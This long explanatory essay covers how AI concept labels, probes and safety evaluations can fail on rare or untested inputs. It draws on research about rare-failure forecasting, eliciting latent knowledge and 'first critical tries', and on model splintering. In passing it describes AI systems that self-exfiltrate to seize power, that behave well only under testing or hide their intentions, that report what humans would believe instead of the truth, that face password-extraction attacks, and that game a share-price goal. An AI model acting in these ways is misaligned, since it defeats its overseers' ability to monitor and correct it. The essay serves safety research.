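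The limit applies to the whole mix of inputs in the test, not to each kind separately. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also works for subgroups such as an age group, where n is the number of people in the subgroup. A million random tests would contain only one novel input on average, and passing on that one input is compatible with a failure rate on novel inputs as high as 95%. Lowering the limit for novel inputs to 10% takes about 30 of them with no failures, or about 30 million random tests.

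Even meeting one novel input takes a long time. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of random tests needed to meet a kind of input with frequency ε at least once, with probability 1 − η:

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

If one in a million inputs is novel, a tester would need about 3 million tests (m) for a 95% chance of meeting one. A service that receives 100 million inputs a day would process that many in 43 minutes. Because the label in the example fails on only 30% of novel inputs, the tester would need about 10 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure. By then the tester would also have seen about 1,000 ordinary failures, and would have to notice that a few of the failures were different.

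OpenAI has come closer than most developers to testing at this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2 after release.

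Simulating conversations is a good way to measure common misbehaviour, but Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%. At 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times daily.

Instead of drawing inputs at random, testers can write the ones they are worried about or search for ones that make a model fail. But finding a failure this way doesn't tell them how often it will occur in use, so the frequency in the formula stays unknown. Srivastava also proves that no search strategy helps much in the worst case, where the dangerous inputs are scattered without any pattern. Real dangerous inputs probably follow some pattern, so a tester with a good guess about what they look like should do much better than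 chance.

### When the mix of inputs changes

So far the novel inputs have been equally rare in testing and in use. They may become more common after release, and then the tested agreement no longer applies directly. There is a standard way to carry an error rate from one mix of inputs to another. Write f_test and f_use for the frequencies in testing and in use, and let ν be the largest value that f_use / f_test takes for any kind of input. Then

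Σ f_use · d = Σ (f_use / f_test) · f_test · d ≤ ν · Σ f_test · d

The divergence in use is at most ν times the divergence in testing. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, state this bound for prediction errors and note that it can be too pessimistic. The bound assumes that the right answer for each input is the same in testing and in use.

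Suppose the share of novel inputs in the example rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The ratio ν is then 1,000, so the bound on divergence rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. The actual divergence rises only to 0.0004. The bound is higher because it covers the case in which every failure in testing was on the kind of input that became more common. Expected harm, however, rises almost a thousandfold, from 0.0031 to about 3. A developer who tracked only the label's error rate after release would see it quadruple from a very low level and might not be alarmed.

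A guarantee can fail when the mix of inputs changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that decline to act when they are unsure, and tests them on CLINC, a public collection of requests to a digital assistant. Requests outside the assistant's scope make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test set. When their share rose to 30%, the precision of a system tuned on the old mix fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new mix raised precision to 0.935, but the system then acted on fewer than half of the requests.

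That repair works because the pool contained some out-of-scope requests. If f_test is zero for an input that occurs in use, the ratio has no finite value and there is no bound. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, illustrate the problem with a square cut into four quarters. The correct answer is "yes" in the top half and "no" in the bottom half, but the training examples come only from the top left and the bottom right. A rule based on height gets all of them right, and so does a rule that answers "yes" on the left and "no" on the right. In the other two quarters, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. No amount of data from the first two quarters can distinguish the rules, so the error rate in the other two could be anything from 0 to 100%. Likewise, a label's error rate could be anything on kinds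 of input that were never sampled in testing, including situations that nobody can stage in advance.

Srivastava shows that the difficulty begins well before the test frequency reaches zero. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that meets snow rarely in testing but on nearly every trip once it belongs to someone in a snowy region. Take two cars that behave identically except in snow, where one is safe and the other is not. If snow has frequency ε in testing and δ in use, and the expected loss in snow differs by L from the loss elsewhere, then any estimate made from m random test drives will be wrong for at least one of the cars by an average of at least

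(δ · L / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

If each test drive has a 1 in 10,000 chance of snow, there are 1,000 test drives, and the owner drives only in snow, this comes to about 0.23 · L. That is because there is a 90% chance that no test drive involves snow, in which case the two cars have identical records.

Srivastava suggests looking inside the model as a way around this limit. If a probe can recognise when the model has switched to its dangerous behaviour, the number of samples needed no longer depends on how rare that was in testing. It depends on the probe's quality,

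γ = (share of safe inputs it passes) + (share of dangerous inputs it flags) − 1

When γ = 0.9, about 49,000 samples each from testing and use are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The proof assumes γ is known. To measure it, a developer needs examples of the dangerous inputs and samples from actual use, but the usage samples are not available before release. The probe's output is also a concept label, so if it diverges on the dangerous inputs, the real γ is lower than the developer believes and the risk estimate will be wrong.

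### Forecasting failures that testing missed

Some inputs that pass a test come much closer to failing than others, and counting only the failures discards this information. Several groups have used these near misses to estimate how often a model will give harmful answers. They don't study labels, but a developer could use similar methods to estimate how often a probe will misjudge inputs, based on how close it comes to misjudging each one it is tested on.

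Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the fact that a language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same query. A query that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance, p, the query's elicitation probability, and turn it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for the highest scores log S(ψ) is often close to a straight line:

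log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. The worst of n deployment queries should be about as rare as one in n, so setting S to 1/n gives its predicted score, −(log n + b) / a.

In their main experiments, language models wrote up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they got within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the combinations of model and sample size they tried. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous kind of mistake, only 34% of the time. The method also worked fairly well for models choosing power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The largest deployments they simulated were about 1,000 times larger than the test sets.

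To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, rather than of any harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less computation. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, and sample from this altered model. They then use importance sampling, which weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the altered one. The average of these weights over all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's p.

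They tried it on 313 harmful queries and five open models, and it matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This is useful because such failures are widespread. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at every step. After 10,000 random samples per query, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries.

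The vector that alters the model is itself a kind of concept label, for harmfulness or refusal, but a poor vector does not bias the estimate, because the importance weights correct for the difference between the two models. It does make the estimate noisier, and a few hundred samples could still miss a kind of harm that the altered model almost never produces.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a query can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each query 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about demeaning someone because of their gender, the most harmful rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. That is a 300-million-fold increase, so the risk measured on one query is a poor guide to the risk on even very similar queries.

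The researchers then forecast the worst case on "unseen" queries and did well, but nearly every unseen query had a near-copy in the test set. They had pooled the rewordings and put a random 30% into the test set, so the chance that none of a question's 25 rewordings landed there was 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500.

A third method starts by choosing the mix of inputs explicitly. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts with a mathematical recipe, keep the ones that produce the worst behaviour, look for worse ones near those, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model rambles at extreme length, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied a lot with the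 recipe, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as expected deployment rates.

### Why the forecasts fail on novel inputs

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. The assumption is false if testing left out a kind of input that appears in deployment. Even when the assumption is true, the forecast can fail. If novel inputs make up one in a million queries in both distributions, a test set of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one, so the ten highest scores will almost certainly come from ordinary inputs. Extending the line through those scores to a million inputs then predicts how high ordinary inputs will score, but the worst input in that deployment may well be a novel one with a much higher score.

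Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only about a third of their cases, using queries that language models had generated for one substance at a time. Real messages are probably more varied, so a small test set could more easily miss an entire kind of message.

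In a separate experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum created the problem on purpose. They told a model to keep a password secret and collected prompts that tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast was far too low. A better forecasting method would not solve this, because no method that uses only common inputs can predict a model's scores on rare ones if the common scores carry little information about them.

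The researchers therefore trained the model until its worst scores in large sets of prompts were close to the line fitted to its worst scores in small sets. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training. The model also became much less likely to reveal the password. But the training sets contained the optimised attacks, so the researchers already had examples of the rare kind of input they wanted to forecast.

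## Why the most dangerous situations cannot be tested in advance

Schwarzer and Niekum could prepare a model for rare attacks because they already had some of the attacks. Developers who worry that an AI system might seize power have no such examples and could not safely collect them. In a 2025 essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the central difficulty in making advanced AI safe.

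### Safe inputs and dangerous inputs

An AI goes rogue, in Carlsmith's sense, when it seeks power against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for example by copying itself out of a company's computers. A dangerous input is a situation in which the AI has a real option to cause a catastrophe this way. On a safe input it has no such option. Developers can train and test the AI on safe inputs as much as they like, but they need its good behaviour to carry over to dangerous ones. If it doesn't, they may no longer be able to retrain the AI.

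"Input" here means the AI's whole situation, including the text in front of it, its history, and the tools it can use. A story about an unguarded server is therefore a different input from a real unguarded server. Two inputs can contain the same words and differ only in whether a reviewer who could block a harmful action is watching.

The problem Carlsmith describes for behaviour also affects concept labels. Suppose a developer has a feature labelled "planning to escape". Tests can show that it fires when the model writes about escapes or acts one out on instruction. The developer wants it to fire when the model has the means to escape and is planning to use them, but testing that directly would require giving the model those means. The same pattern may well be active in both cases, but all the evidence for this comes from safe inputs. Carlsmith hopes interpretability will help developers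 predict what an AI will do on dangerous inputs, which requires the labels to remain accurate on those inputs.

People sometimes trust an agent that nobody has tested. In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith is confident that a friend called Bob would not commit murder if given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Carlsmith bases this confidence on Bob's past behaviour, the history of human behaviour, and some inside knowledge of how people think. Bob also has an incentive not to kill, because he would prefer to stay out of prison.

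The example of Bob offers limited reassurance about AI. Millions of people have held a loaded gun near a friend, and very few have fired, but no such record exists for AI systems that could take over the world. On the other hand, developers can put an AI through a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time and compare the results across versions, which nobody can do with Bob. Carlsmith thinks such experiments might justify as much trust in an AI's motives as people have in a human's, but would not want to give a human the option of taking over the world either.

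An AI also needs to be safe only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one that someone can imagine. An input that never occurs adds nothing to expected harm. Developers can reduce the number of dangerous inputs by restricting the AI to narrow tasks on an isolated computer, but this makes the AI less useful, since the most valuable work tends to give it more influence over the real world. Developers also have to foresee which dangerous inputs will occur, and an AI in heavy use may meet so many inputs that failures too rare to show up in testing start to appear.

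### Why an input can be missing from the tests

The most obvious reason is that the input is too dangerous to stage. Developers can try a fake, such as a server that looks unguarded but leads nowhere. Carlsmith thinks convincing fakes would make a big difference, because developers could observe the AI's choice without risking the consequences. But fakes work only if the AI can't tell they are fake, and recent models often suspect they are being tested.

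Other inputs would be safe to test but do not exist yet. Carlsmith's examples include worlds in which somebody has cured cancer, the AI itself has become much more intelligent, or somebody has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody had found the primes when Carlsmith was writing, but an AI that saw them could check them in a fraction of a second by multiplying them together. A tester who doesn't know the primes can't fake them, so if an AI would behave differently once it saw them, no test run before they were found could reveal this.

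Developers may also have a few examples of a type of input, but not enough to train on. A task that takes many months or needs very expensive equipment might give them only a handful of results before they have to decide. That is too few to rule out a failure rate above 10%, which takes about 30 tests with no failures, as calculated earlier.

As AI gets more capable, fewer inputs are safe, unless developers get better at limiting its options. Almost any conversation with a weak chatbot is safe. Carlsmith suggests that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, might be so manipulative that any substantial conversation with it would be dangerous. If it were good enough at hacking, it might be dangerous to run on most existing computer systems. In the extreme case, no inputs would be safe, and developers could learn nothing about the new AI before exposing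 themselves to it.

Developers can make a test safe either by testing a less capable AI or by giving the same AI fewer options, for example in a sealed environment. Carlsmith prefers that they first make the AI more capable while it is contained, study it there, and only then give it more options, so that they don't face an unfamiliar system and a dangerous situation at the same time. But a more capable AI is harder to contain, so developers may have to rely increasingly on tests of weaker ones. This is a particular problem for concept labels, because a new model needs new features and probes, and a label's good record on the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one.

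If a kind of input is missing from the tests, the results put no upper limit on how often a label could fail on it. A few examples let testers estimate a limit, but it may be too loose to be useful.

### Questions that humans cannot check

A developer may be able to stage an input safely and still not know the right answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a thought experiment to illustrate this problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI searches many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to humans.

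Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predictor must still represent the tampering somewhere in its internal activity, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera shows afterwards. The researchers call such information latent knowledge, and the problem is how to extract it.

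The natural approach is to train a "reporter", an extra part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?". It does much the same job as a probe. Its training examples have to come from situations simple enough for people to know the answer, because people would often label the others incorrectly. The hope is that a reporter that is honest about simple situations will also be honest about complicated ones.

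Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers accordingly.
- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the list of actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

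Write t(x) for the translator's answer in situation x, h(x) for the simulator's, and a(x) for the answer in the training data. If people judge every training situation correctly, then t(x) = h(x) = a(x) for all of them. Training adds up a penalty ℓ for the mismatch between the reporter's answer and the one in the data, so

Σ ℓ(t(x), a(x)) = Σ ℓ(h(x), a(x))

The two reporters agree on every tested example, so more examples of the same kind cannot distinguish them. When the thief has fooled the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If training has produced the simulator, the label "the diamond is safe" is wrong in exactly the situations for which the developer wanted a reporter.

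Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If people misjudge 1% of the training situations, the translator's answers differ from the data 1% of the time, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score, so training favours the simulator.

ARC later ran a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describe two worlds in which the camera shows the same thing, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The simulator has to give the same answer in both because a person would see no difference. One honourable mention went to a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. But a reporter might also earn the reward by varying its answers with a hidden fact unrelated to the diamond.

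Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a proposal fails, even an unlikely one, so they do not show that training would produce the simulator. They grant that direct translation may be the most natural way to answer the questions. Li and colleagues' bracket experiments give some idea of what to expect. Two rules fitted the training data equally well there too, and some models followed one rule while others followed the other. A developer who trains a single reporter would not know whether it was a direct translator or a simulator.

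*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how good the oversight is, across a range of levels, and then asking it in use to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. The paper cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, which suggests that they have the knowledge the method tries to elicit. But training doesn't include an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on a pattern continuing beyond the levels of oversight that anyone has tried.

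The vault is also an easy case in one respect, because everyone agrees on what it means for a diamond to be gone. With a label such as "manipulation", people might still disagree about whether it applies, even after the AI had honestly told them everything it knew.

### When retraining can repair the damage

Untested inputs would be much less worrying if developers could correct mistakes on them before they did serious harm. This is possible in what Christiano calls a "low-stakes" setting, where no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In particular, the AI must not be able to corrupt its own training or seize control of resources before anyone can respond.

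Under these conditions, developers do not have to anticipate strange inputs. When a new kind of input causes some mistakes, they add those cases to the training data, and the mistakes become less frequent. Developers could repair a concept label the same way. McKenzie and colleagues' probe, for instance, improved noticeably with as few as 32 examples from a new setting.

Christiano also gives a formal version. An AI receives a series of inputs and gives an output y_t at each step t. The bound uses the following quantities:

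- T is the number of decisions.
- U_t(y) is the expected value of the whole outcome if the AI gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned model would from then on. An aligned model is one that does what its developers intend.
- ρ is the largest possible difference in U_t between two outputs at the same step, which is the most that a single decision can cost.
- k is the delay before retraining catches up. The developers can train on everything up to step t in time for the decision at step t + k.

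The goal is for the AI's total value to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T.

To see where this comes from, let y*_t be the output an aligned model would give at step t. The loss from the AI's actual decision is

Δ_t = U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)

U_t assumes aligned behaviour after step t, so the value left after one decision is the value at the start of the next. The individual losses therefore add up exactly to the total loss. Each is at most ρ, so the total over T decisions could reach ρT. But a learner that keeps correcting itself should make smaller mistakes over time. For some well-behaved learning problems, mathematicians have proved that the total loss then grows only in proportion to √T. These proofs don't cover neural networks, but Christiano argues more informally that a similar bound should hold for them.

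Suppose a developer retrains an AI once a day, each day's work counts as one decision (k = 1), and the fixed multiple is also 1. After 100 days, the total loss is at most 10ρ, compared with a worst case of 100ρ. After 10,000 days, it is at most 100ρ, compared with 10,000ρ. The limit on the average daily loss therefore falls from 10% of ρ to 1%, even if the inputs keep changing.

If one day's work could destroy everything of value, V, then ρ = V, and after 100 days the bound allows a loss of 10V. Nobody can lose more than V, so the bound no longer rules anything out, including the loss of everything on the first day. Retraining does not help after such a loss, because no later decisions are worth improving. The bound guarantees that something survives 10,000 days only if a single day's work can destroy no more than 1% of V.

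The guarantee also requires the developers to judge correctly how good each decision was. If the thief has fooled the camera, the developers will reward the AI for losing the diamond, and retraining will make the mistake more frequent. Low stakes therefore help with inputs that were unavailable during testing, but not with inputs that humans can't judge. Christiano accepts that harm can still build up through many small steps that nobody understands.

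### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the decisive test of superintelligence will be nothing like a low-stakes setting. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes the time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after. They think developers have only one try at making this transition safely, because a serious failure afterward would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

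Yudkowsky makes the argument most fully in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), much of which is about space probes. NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment on the ground, but no ground test reproduced those eleven months.

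Engineers could fix errors on the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software over the radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they could never send another. Yudkowsky argues that having a way to repair a distant probe doesn't make it accessible, because the repair method can itself fail. A developer who relies on a concept label to detect danger runs a similar risk, because if the label fails on a dangerous input, the developer gets no warning that anything needs repair.

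The moon landing seems to be a counterexample. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), mentions it as a complex project that succeeded on the first attempt. Engineers practised in lower-stakes situations until they had learned enough to be confident about the real one. AI developers could do the same only if they can find situations that resemble an AI takeover closely enough.

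There are two reasons to doubt that AI can be tested in advance the way rockets are. The first is that rocket engineers had a good theory of how their machines worked, while nobody has a comparable theory of what happens inside an AI. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argues that parts of an AI's design will depend on a theory of cognition that has to work on the first high-stakes attempt. The second is that an AI, unlike a rocket part, may behave better when it is being tested. Yudkowsky compares testing weaker AIs to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, a test that a clever thief would pass by returning the ten dollars. Carlsmith is less pessimistic overall, but he also thinks AIs that actively work against safety tests are probably the most worrying part of the problem.

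Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that making AI safe could still be about as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence so far rules this out.

Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a bottle of water has only one try at finding out whether it contains a deadly poison, and people rightly do not worry about this. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need to show that the jump to superintelligence will break methods that worked before. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their book, accepts that a well-understood AI could tolerate some error, but argues that an AI can behave well 95% of the time today for many reasons that would not lead to good results later.

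Some researchers expect a more gradual transition, in which AI passes through many intermediate levels of capability, its failures grow from leaked private data to serious attacks, and developers see which methods are becoming less effective. A commenter on *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* replies that developers would still need to generalise from failures people can survive to ones they can't. Gradual change makes each step smaller, which should make extrapolation easier, but it helps less if AIs become good at hiding their intentions well before they can take over. Developers would then catch only the AIs that can't yet hide their intentions well, and these may differ from more capable AIs in the ways that matter.

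The disagreement is about whether developers can learn enough from weaker AIs, since Yudkowsky does not claim that they can learn nothing. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks writes that each new level of capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker AIs can lower it substantially. Marks thinks Yudkowsky's writing neglects the most plausible ways this could work. Another commenter calls the question quantitative and doubts that the essay's arguments can settle it. That seems right, because one example of careful testing failing (the Mars Observer) and one of it succeeding (the moon landing) don't establish the odds for AI.

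If an AI does turn down its first real chance to take over, developers learn something. Carlsmith counts this as meaningful evidence that their approach works, and the AI could then help them prepare for its successors. How much they learn depends on what an untrustworthy AI would have done. Suppose the developers had thought it equally likely that the AI was trustworthy or not. If an untrustworthy one would take the first chance 90% of the time, a refusal raises the probability that the AI is trustworthy from 50% to

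0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

If an AI is 50% likely to be trustworthy, and an untrustworthy one would take its first opportunity to misbehave only 10% of the time, then seeing the AI pass up that opportunity raises the probability that it is trustworthy only to about 53%. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI may refuse because it expects better options later. Each move to a more powerful AI also brings new dangerous inputs, and every move has to succeed. With a 99% chance of success each time, the chance of getting through 100 of them is about 37%.

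Developers might also be able to avoid the critical try, which Carlsmith defines as the first point at which AIs could disempower humanity if they chose to. He distinguishes cases by how many AIs would have to choose this and whether they would need to coordinate. He thinks people should aim for a world in which no AI could ever succeed alone, for instance by keeping power widely distributed and defences strong. Ruling out success by many AIs together is harder, because the best check on one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs. Still, each limit on what a single AI can do lowers ρ, the most harm that one decision can cause, and brings developers closer to the low-stakes setting, where they have time to find a failing label and fix it.

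## How advanced AI creates situations that no label was tested on

Developers can fix a failing label only if they know the right answer. Sometimes the world changes in a way that leaves everybody unsure what the right answer is, as happened with the word "dead" in the mid-twentieth century.

### When the signs of death came apart

The heart and lungs keep the brain alive, and the brain keeps the body breathing. Neither system lasts long without the other unless a machine takes over, as Clinton (2025) explains in *Defining Death Anew*. A doctor who found no heartbeat could therefore safely assume that the brain had died or soon would. Mechanical ventilators broke this link because they could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Heart surgery created the opposite case. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* describes how surgeons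 stop the heart while a bypass machine keeps blood flowing, so the brain survives.

| | Brain still works | Brain has permanently stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Heart beats** | Living person | Patient on a ventilator |
| **Heart has stopped** | Surgery patient on a bypass machine | Dead person |

Before these machines, almost everyone was in the top left or the bottom right of the table, except during the few minutes between one organ stopping and the other. "The heart has stopped" and "the brain has stopped" were either both true or both false of nearly every body a doctor examined, so experience could not show which of them people meant by "dead". Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath's square likewise had training examples in only two of its four quarters. In medicine, technology produced patients who belonged in the table's other two quarters.

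The courts faced this problem first. In 1957 a car crash in Arkansas killed a man at the scene, and his wife died in hospital 17 days later, reportedly without waking up. A petitioner argued that the two had died at the same moment and offered medical evidence. The state's supreme court refused to consider the evidence because it regarded the definition of death as settled and anyone still breathing as alive.

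*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a report by a Harvard Medical School committee, recounts the case and proposes a new criterion for death. It says the old test of no heartbeat had been "sufficiently accurate" until modern resuscitation. Under the proposal, doctors should also declare a patient dead if the patient didn't respond even to pain, made no movement or attempt to breathe, and had no reflexes. A flat recording of brain waves would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors would have to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out sedatives and a very low body temperature.

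No experiment had shown that these patients were dead. The committee chose to count them as dead and gave two practical reasons: the burden on families and hospitals, and disputes over organs for transplant. It advised doctors to declare death before switching off the ventilator, since otherwise they would be switching it off on someone the law still counted as alive.

After this choice, some philosophers still wanted to count the permanent loss of consciousness as death, even if the patient breathed unaided, while some doctors wanted to wait until the brain was physically destroyed. A model law of 1981, now in force in 37 US states, accepts both the heart and the brain standard. According to Clinton, its drafters avoided saying how the two are related, so that more states would adopt it. An attempt to revise the law began in 2020 and stopped in 2023 without agreement.

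The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* mentions Jahi McMath, whom doctors declared dead twice: in 2013 under California law, because of the state of her brain, and in 2018 under New Jersey law, because her circulation had stopped. New machines keep raising questions about death, most recently over a procedure that keeps blood flowing through a donor's organs during retrieval, as Stein (2026) reports in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*.

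### Model splintering

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, use death as their first example. A police AI that had learned the old definition would go around arresting heart transplant surgeons. The process has four steps:

1. A person or an AI has a picture of the world, made up of features and of how often they occur together.
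2. A concept refers to a bundle of features that nearly always occur together. For death these include unconsciousness, no breathing, no heartbeat and, eventually, decay. Any one of the reliable features is enough to recognise the whole bundle.
3. Something changes, such as the available technology or what the AI knows or can do, and the features come apart.
4. The old word now fits some of the features in a case and not others, and somebody has to decide how to go on using it. Armstrong calls this concept extrapolation, and the aim is to preserve as much of the old meaning as possible.

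Franklin and colleagues think every concept outside mathematics can splinter, because every such concept rests on correlations.

Armstrong sketches a formal version in an interview for a podcast on AI safety research, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Let P_old be the probabilities that the old picture of the world gives to combinations of its features, and P_new the probabilities in the new picture. Let T translate descriptions in the new terms into the old ones. The test is whether

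T(P_new) = P_old

Armstrong uses the example of a gas, which the old picture describes by pressure, volume and temperature, linked by a simple law, and the new picture describes as atoms bouncing around. If averaging over the atoms reproduces the old law exactly, the new picture only adds detail, and the old concepts still apply. If the gas contains several types of atom, the result may differ from the old law, in which case the old picture was partly wrong. In the old picture of death, the probability of a heart beating in a body whose brain had permanently stopped was almost zero. After ventilators were introduced, it was clearly above zero.

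Armstrong is unsure that this is the right formalism and says it may be too general. Toy examples where extrapolation succeeds are easy to construct in it, and so are ones where it fails, so the formalism can't be used to predict which concepts will survive a change. Armstrong thinks that question mostly has to be answered by experiments.

The cases lie on a continuum. A car repainted in a new colour is at the easy end, because everybody still calls it a car. Temperature is further along. Physicists turned it into a precise quantity relating energy to entropy, while the study of how people feel heat and cold developed separately. Both came directly from everyday remarks like "it feels hot today".

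Armstrong's hard case is an AI chief executive, trained on examples of good and bad business decisions to increase the company's share price. It has the company make teddy bears that are partly sentient and partly grown from cloned human brain tissue, and it hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans the toys, and the company closes. As the AI planned, this leaves the shareholders with the only bears in existence, which bring them status, listen well and manage their online accounts.

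Two concepts splinter in this story. The first is value for shareholders, which used to go along with the share price. This ambiguity can be resolved, at least roughly, by comparing what the toys are worth to their owners with what the shares were worth. The second is the morality of making and owning such creatures, which resemble pets in some ways and servants in others, and contain human tissue. Armstrong could judge this acceptable or wrong, and would first want to know more, such as whether the toys suffer.

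### Three things that can go wrong on a new input

A feature or probe trained on old cases will respond in some way to a repainted car, a ventilator patient or a living toy. Whether a tester could tell that the response was wrong depends on the human concept.

**People know the answer, but the model's response differs.** Franklin and colleagues cite a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images but mostly detected the tube that doctors insert to treat them, which made it useless for untreated patients. They also cite an AI trained to play a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI tended to ignore it and run to the right. People agree on what a collapsed lung or a coin is, so testers can count the errors and add the missing cases to the training data. Almost all the measured failures of concept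 labels are of this type, including the features that missed Serbian sentences and the probes that flagged requests for bread recipes.

It is hard to know which cases are missing from the tests. Armstrong describes a simple set of images, each showing either a handwritten zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features in each image, the upper digit and the lower digit. A classifier could just as well use the top left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. The distinction between the upper and lower digits matters only once images show a zero above a one. Likewise, people testing a concept label cannot tell which of its many possible readings they need to separate until they know which features will stop occurring together.

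For some inputs, the human concept has no settled answer, as with the patients of 1968 and Armstrong's living toys. Until people decide how the concept applies to such inputs, a label's error rate on them is undefined, and collecting more of them won't help.

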